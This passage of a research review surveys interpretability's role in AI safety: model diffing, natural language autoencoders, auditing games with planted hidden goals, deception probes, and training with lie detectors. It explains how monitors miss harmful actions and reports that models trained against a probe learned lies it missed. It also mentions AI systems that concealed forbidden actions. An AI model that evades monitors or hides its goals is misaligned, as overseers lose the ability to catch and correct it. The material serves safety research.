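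*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) is the most extensive criticism of these lists. It argues that interpretability research can speed up dangerous AI as well as safety work, and that training against an interpretability tool partly trains the model to trick the tool. The author also doubts that examining random parts of a network would reveal deception, and lists other ways to study or prevent deception.

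More broadly, the critique's author thought that, with advanced AI possibly close, too many junior researchers were going into interpretability and too few into governance and coordination between developers. The author believed that enough coordination could prevent catastrophe on its own, but that interpretability alone could not.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that this was the wrong way to judge new science. Nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before anyone understood it, and Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought interpretability was worth doing because it was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning. The author objected that this defence would excuse any research programme from scrutiny. Another commenter said that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning should work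 on one directly and use interpretability to find out where it fails. Ngo replied that such theories had done little to connect networks to the real world they model, but agreed that too many people were probably working on interpretability. The possibility of unforeseeable discoveries is a reason to do some of this research, but it doesn't show how much to do.

Rohin Shah, who had summarised the 2020 post for the Alignment Newsletter and by 2023 worked at Google DeepMind, gave more specific uses. If tools could automatically check what a model was thinking about when it answered, debaters could criticise each other's reasoning as well as their arguments. The same tools could help explain a warning shot (a harmful incident short of catastrophe) by showing whether the model was deceptive, had learned the wrong goal or simply lacked a relevant fact. Shah also said that the two technical objections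 apply to every method for building aligned models. Any such method might help make AI more capable, and any training signal might teach a model to game it. The author largely accepted this and said that most alignment work was less important than governance.

After that exchange, the stronger objection was about results. One commenter noted that when researchers replaced part of a model with their explanation of it, the model usually performed worse than a far smaller one, even though they had picked the parts easiest to explain. Nanda later largely sided with Ngo and Shah. The critic eventually became more optimistic about interpretability because of new methods, but stood by the advice on priorities.

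### Google DeepMind's list of December 2025

Two years later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a change of direction for Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks as completely as possible. The researchers wrote that complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very partial understanding.

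The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. These tools rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope to be able to read. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately a given number of features reproduced the original activity, but nobody knew how useful it was to reduce the error. Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting from a task with a measurable result, chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on safety. Shah had similarly argued in 2023 that practical tasks expose researchers' mistakes, because researchers fail at them if their understanding is wrong.

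In a companion list, the team set out where it expected such work to help, starting with explaining particular incidents. If a model puts a security flaw into code that monitors other AI systems, it may be scheming or just confused. Developers need to know which, because scheming calls for a far more serious response. The team described its goal as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators would need only enough evidence to show that a model schemed on one occasion. The team acknowledged that this is easier than proving a model aligned, which would require ruling out every hidden motive in every situation. It also acknowledged that explaining incidents doesn't tell developers what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving them. Kirk and colleagues had considered that possibility one of the most convincing reasons for interpretability research.

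The second route is to support other safety work. Researchers would compare models, as proposed in 2020, but for the more modest purpose of seeing what a safety technique changed. Missing a change would only make their feedback less complete, whereas in amplification it could undermine trust in every later model.

The third route is monitoring. Probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, can be used to check for deception or sabotage while the model is in use. They need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it.

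The last is to use a model's internals in training. The team expected strong enough optimisation to break any such method, so it preferred a gentle push towards the safe solution when a model could learn either a safe or an unsafe one. It also said developers should always compare the results with those from better training data. This puts the team between the two sides of the 2022 dispute.

The team also described an obstacle missing from the earlier lists. Many recent models reason at length in text before they answer. A network with 50 layers might perform about 100 steps in sequence to produce one word, but about 100,000 over a thousand words of reasoning. The model often copies its final answer from the reasoning, so researchers must find out which earlier step mattered. It also picks each word partly at random, and many standard tools can't trace causes through a random choice.

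Ngo objected to the new approach for much the same reason as in 2023. Ngo argued that researchers who ask how their work will be useful within ten years will miss discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee, as Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of theirs. One commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

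### Anthropic's priorities of December 2026

A year after DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult to obtain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The change came partly because developers can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, tools that read their internal activity become more important.

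Another reason was that misbehaviour was no longer hypothetical, since Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

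The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The pair improves when the description preserves more information, but the training does not directly reward the description for being true.

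Tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but Lindsey judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor has to be very accurate when harmful actions are rare. Suppose it checks ten million actions, ten of them harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real, and it may still miss one of the ten harmful actions.

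### The 2020 routes compared with later ones

| Route | 2020 post | Later lists that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping overseers in amplification or recursive reward modelling | Yes | Hubinger; Nanda (5th) |
| Exposing dishonest debaters | Yes | Hubinger |
| Comparing models | Yes | DeepMind, mainly as feedback on safety techniques |
| Training signals from internals | Yes | Hubinger; Nanda (13th); DeepMind, with gentle pressure |
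| Detecting mesa-optimisers or deception | Yes | Hubinger; Nanda (2nd); Murphy |
| Auditing finished models | Briefly, with doubts | Nanda (3rd) |
| Microscope AI | No | Hubinger; Nanda (17th) |
| Coordination between developers | No | Nanda (19th) |
| Regulation | No | Nanda (18th) |
| Monitoring in deployment | No | DeepMind; Lindsey |
| Incident investigation | No | DeepMind; Lindsey |

Both laboratories prioritize monitoring and incident investigation, which the 2020 post does not cover. Kirk and colleagues wrote about systems that nobody had yet built, so they concentrated on how to train them. The laboratories have models in wide use, and some have already caused harm.

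The post's distinction between questions and tasks still applies to the new routes. Investigating an incident is much like answering a research question, since specialists can spend weeks on one serious case and use whatever tools they have. Monitoring is a task in the strictest sense, because the tool has to produce an answer without a specialist's help, and with little compute, every time the model acts. A method that is good enough for investigations may therefore be far too slow or unreliable for monitoring.

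## How the post's suggestions have fared in experiments

Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner proposed no experiments, but researchers have since tested several of their ideas or similar ones. Most of these tests use ordinary language models rather than systems built by amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling.

### Comparing models

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internals of two models. It takes both models' internal activity as they process the same text and learns a single list of features, which researchers hope will correspond to concepts. Each feature has one strength, which applies to both models, and two directions, one for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs the activity of models A and B by adding up the features:

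$$h_A(x) \approx b_A + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A \qquad h_B(x) \approx b_B + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B$$

Here h(x) is a model's activity on text x at a chosen layer, f_j(x) is the strength of feature j, d_j is that feature's direction in the model, and b is a constant. If a feature's direction has almost no length in model A, the feature appears to exist only in model B.

A feature that looks new in the fine-tuned model can already exist in the original. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with the version that Google had trained to chat. Standard crosscoder training penalises each feature in proportion to the length of its two directions, one for each model. If a concept is weaker in the original model, training may shrink that model's direction to zero, because the smaller penalty outweighs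 the slightly worse reconstruction. The concept then looks unique to the chat model. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique in this way, and most of them failed the researchers' check of whether they really were.

Minder and colleagues largely fixed this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text. They then tested the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model by adding them to the original model's activity, running the result through the rest of the chat model, and measuring how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens (words or parts of words) of a response, the more specific half of these features closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. But all the crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so a developer using a crosscoder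 to check a round of amplification would miss much of what had changed.

The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. This matters for amplification because a model trained on text about deception already has the concept. The worrying change would be if it started using the concept in its own plans.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different designs by reserving some features for each model in advance. They found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known to look for. But most features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also depended on the training run. A feature for siding with the Chinese Communist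 Party appeared in the Chinese model Qwen in all three runs of the main version, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in Meta's Llama in only two. The method also had problems in early attempts to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, a comparison closer to what amplification requires.

Comparing models may not always require looking inside them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and tested two methods of comparing the answers. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers group these into general hypotheses such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The other method passes the answers through a third model and compares which of its features become active. The two methods were about equally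 accurate on 500 new prompts. Both detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, but only the simpler method detected that this model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

Neither of the methods tested had access to the internals of the models under comparison, so the results don't show how the simple method compares with crosscoders. Both methods also missed a difference that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model, a hidden assumption that the user is female. The assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers, and Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the internals might have revealed it.

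The 2020 post suggested comparing successive reward models in recursive reward modelling. None of these three studies did this or tested whether a chain of comparisons can preserve trust over many rounds.

### Finding hidden goals

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder (NLA), Anthropic's tool for describing internal activity in words, from three copies of a model. The first is the model under study, which supplies a vector of its activity at one point in a text. The second receives this vector in place of a word and describes it, and the third tries to reconstruct it. Training minimises the average error

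$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

where h is the original vector, z is the description and ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. Without preparation the second copy writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it and the third copy on summaries written by Claude.

They tested the tool in an auditing game, using a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had designed for a 2025 study. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An AI auditor wins if it discovers that the model is knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models. In earlier experiments, auditors had succeeded only when they could trace the behaviour to the training data, either directly or through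 a tool trained on that data.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, auditors with the tool won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is an improvement, but auditors with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten audits with a 13% success rate would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. But developers auditing a real model would have no answer key to check the reports against.

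The result also depends on details of the setup. An NLA trained on a later layer of the target mentioned some of the individual preferences but not reward models. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but gave auditors with an NLA another way to succeed. When auditors could search the invented documents, they usually found the fake paper quickly, and the NLA did not help.

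*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, was less favourable to interpretability. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator could chat with a model, use one additional tool and then make ten guesses. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses another language model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

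Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator then ignored or misread. They did not test NLAs, and success was easier to achieve than in Anthropic's game, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

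These studies are weak evidence about mesa-optimisers. Researchers chose the hidden goals and often described them to the model in training text, whereas a mesa-optimiser's goal would emerge without anyone writing it down. AuditBench suggests that this matters, since models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples. A planted behaviour also might not involve any internal search. For example, a model might add chocolate to recipes out of habit. Similarly, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) suggests that a model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may simply have a conditioned reflex.

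Planted behaviours can also be too weak to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 smaller AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An audit of one of the other six may fail even if the auditing tool works well.

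Behaviour that nobody planted gives a more realistic test, although researchers usually have no known cause to check their explanation against. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that, well before it answered, the model was focused heavily on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The investigation showed developers what to fix, whereas Kirk and colleagues had doubted that an audit would give developers a useful next step.

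NLAs also suggested that Claude suspected a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measure by rewriting the prompts from 11 tests to look more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11. Measuring suspicion is useful because a deceptively aligned model would need to recognise tests, but suspicion alone does not show that a model has a hidden goal.

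### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was processing. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text were also more likely to be true.

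Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet the descriptions contained enough information that a separate language model, which saw only the description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

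Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A modified training method slowed this increase and kept most of the gain in useful information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a description can help someone choose between two competing accounts of a model's activity. When the wrong account came from a different conversation, the correct one won all 320 comparisons. When the wrong account differed by a single false claim, the correct one won 60.2% of 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is not clearly better than guessing.

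The test used the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge and gave it the original vector, which a human overseer could not use in this way. However, Denamganaï treated the NLA's description as correct, and Lek and colleagues' results suggest that such descriptions often contain errors too. Both studies checked claims about the text, which an overseer can verify by reading it. An overseer mostly wants to know about the model's plans and motives, and has nothing comparable to check those claims against.

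### Lie detectors for judges

Kirk and colleagues wanted to help the judge of a debate by watching for internal activity that accompanies lying. A probe does this with a simple formula. In its most common form, it estimates the probability that a statement is a lie as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where h is the model's activity at a chosen layer. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples that they have labelled as honest or deceptive. Unlike an NLA, a probe gives only a score. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for statements a model believes to be false outperformed far more expensive monitors that saw only the model's text.

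A probe is limited by the quality of its labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects an opponent to believe. By contrast, a stick insect deceives predators without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door only because whining has worked before.

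It can be hard to tell whether a model is being strategically deceptive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The summaries look the same in both cases, but a detector for strategic deception should flag the first and not necessarily the second.

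The labels have two more problems. In many experiments, researchers tell a model to play a deceptive character, which it may do without intending to mislead. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for false statements instead of deceptive intent, but they still have to know what the model believes.

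Role-play is a particular problem for debate because experiments often assign one agent the false side. A detector that flags everything the agent says in that role would reveal which side it had to argue, but might not work when agents choose their own answers, as they do in the original version of the game.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers better. The judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lie detector would improve the judge's decisions. The paper also summarises earlier research in which debate did better than three other oversight games. In that research, debate's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger, which is when extra help for the judge would be most valuable.

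### Training with a lie detector

Kirk and colleagues warned that punishing detected deceit might only produce cleverer deceit. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a true answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the deceptive answer hides an incident recorded in the model's instructions.

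Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. The simulated labellers scored a true answer 1, a lie that the probe missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1. If the probe catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is more than the score for honesty only if t is below one third.

The trained models lied under much stricter detection than that. Cundy and Gleave mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In one training method, the model wrote several answers to each question and learned from their scores. Models trained this way gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the probe caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. They had learned to tell lies that the probe tended to miss. When the probe caught 95% of lies, a model trained the same way lied in only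 8% of its answers.

A second method, which trained the model on fixed pairs of answers, kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. It gave the model less opportunity to explore what would get past the probe. A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also helped, bringing deception down towards zero at a detection rate of about 70%.

A probe's detection rate depends partly on how many false alarms developers accept. With one false alarm per 1,000 honest answers, the probe caught about 68% of lies, and with one per 100 it caught about 91%. False alarms cost money because a careful labeller has to review each one. Developers who accept fewer of them to save money could therefore end up training a deceptive model instead of an honest one. Many lies that passed the probe still scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught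 them, but with more false alarms.

The experiment used a single dataset and simulated labellers, and Cundy and Gleave were unsure whether the results would hold for much larger models. It also differed from the 2020 proposal, in which a helper would score the current model's own reasoning. The probe affected only the labels and always used the internal activity of the original model, not of the model in training. The trained model could therefore get past the probe by changing what it wrote, but not by changing its internal activity. Under the 2020 proposal, it could do either.

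NLAs currently require too much compute for that role. They generate about 500 tokens for every vector they describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it infeasible to do this for every token of a large training run. Probes require little enough compute, and Cundy and Gleave mention an encouraging case in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman used one to help choose the best of several answers, which reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

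Cundy and Gleave also compare their results with an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The reasoning changed and no longer triggered the monitor. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the 2020 proposal because the penalty applied to text rather than internal activity.
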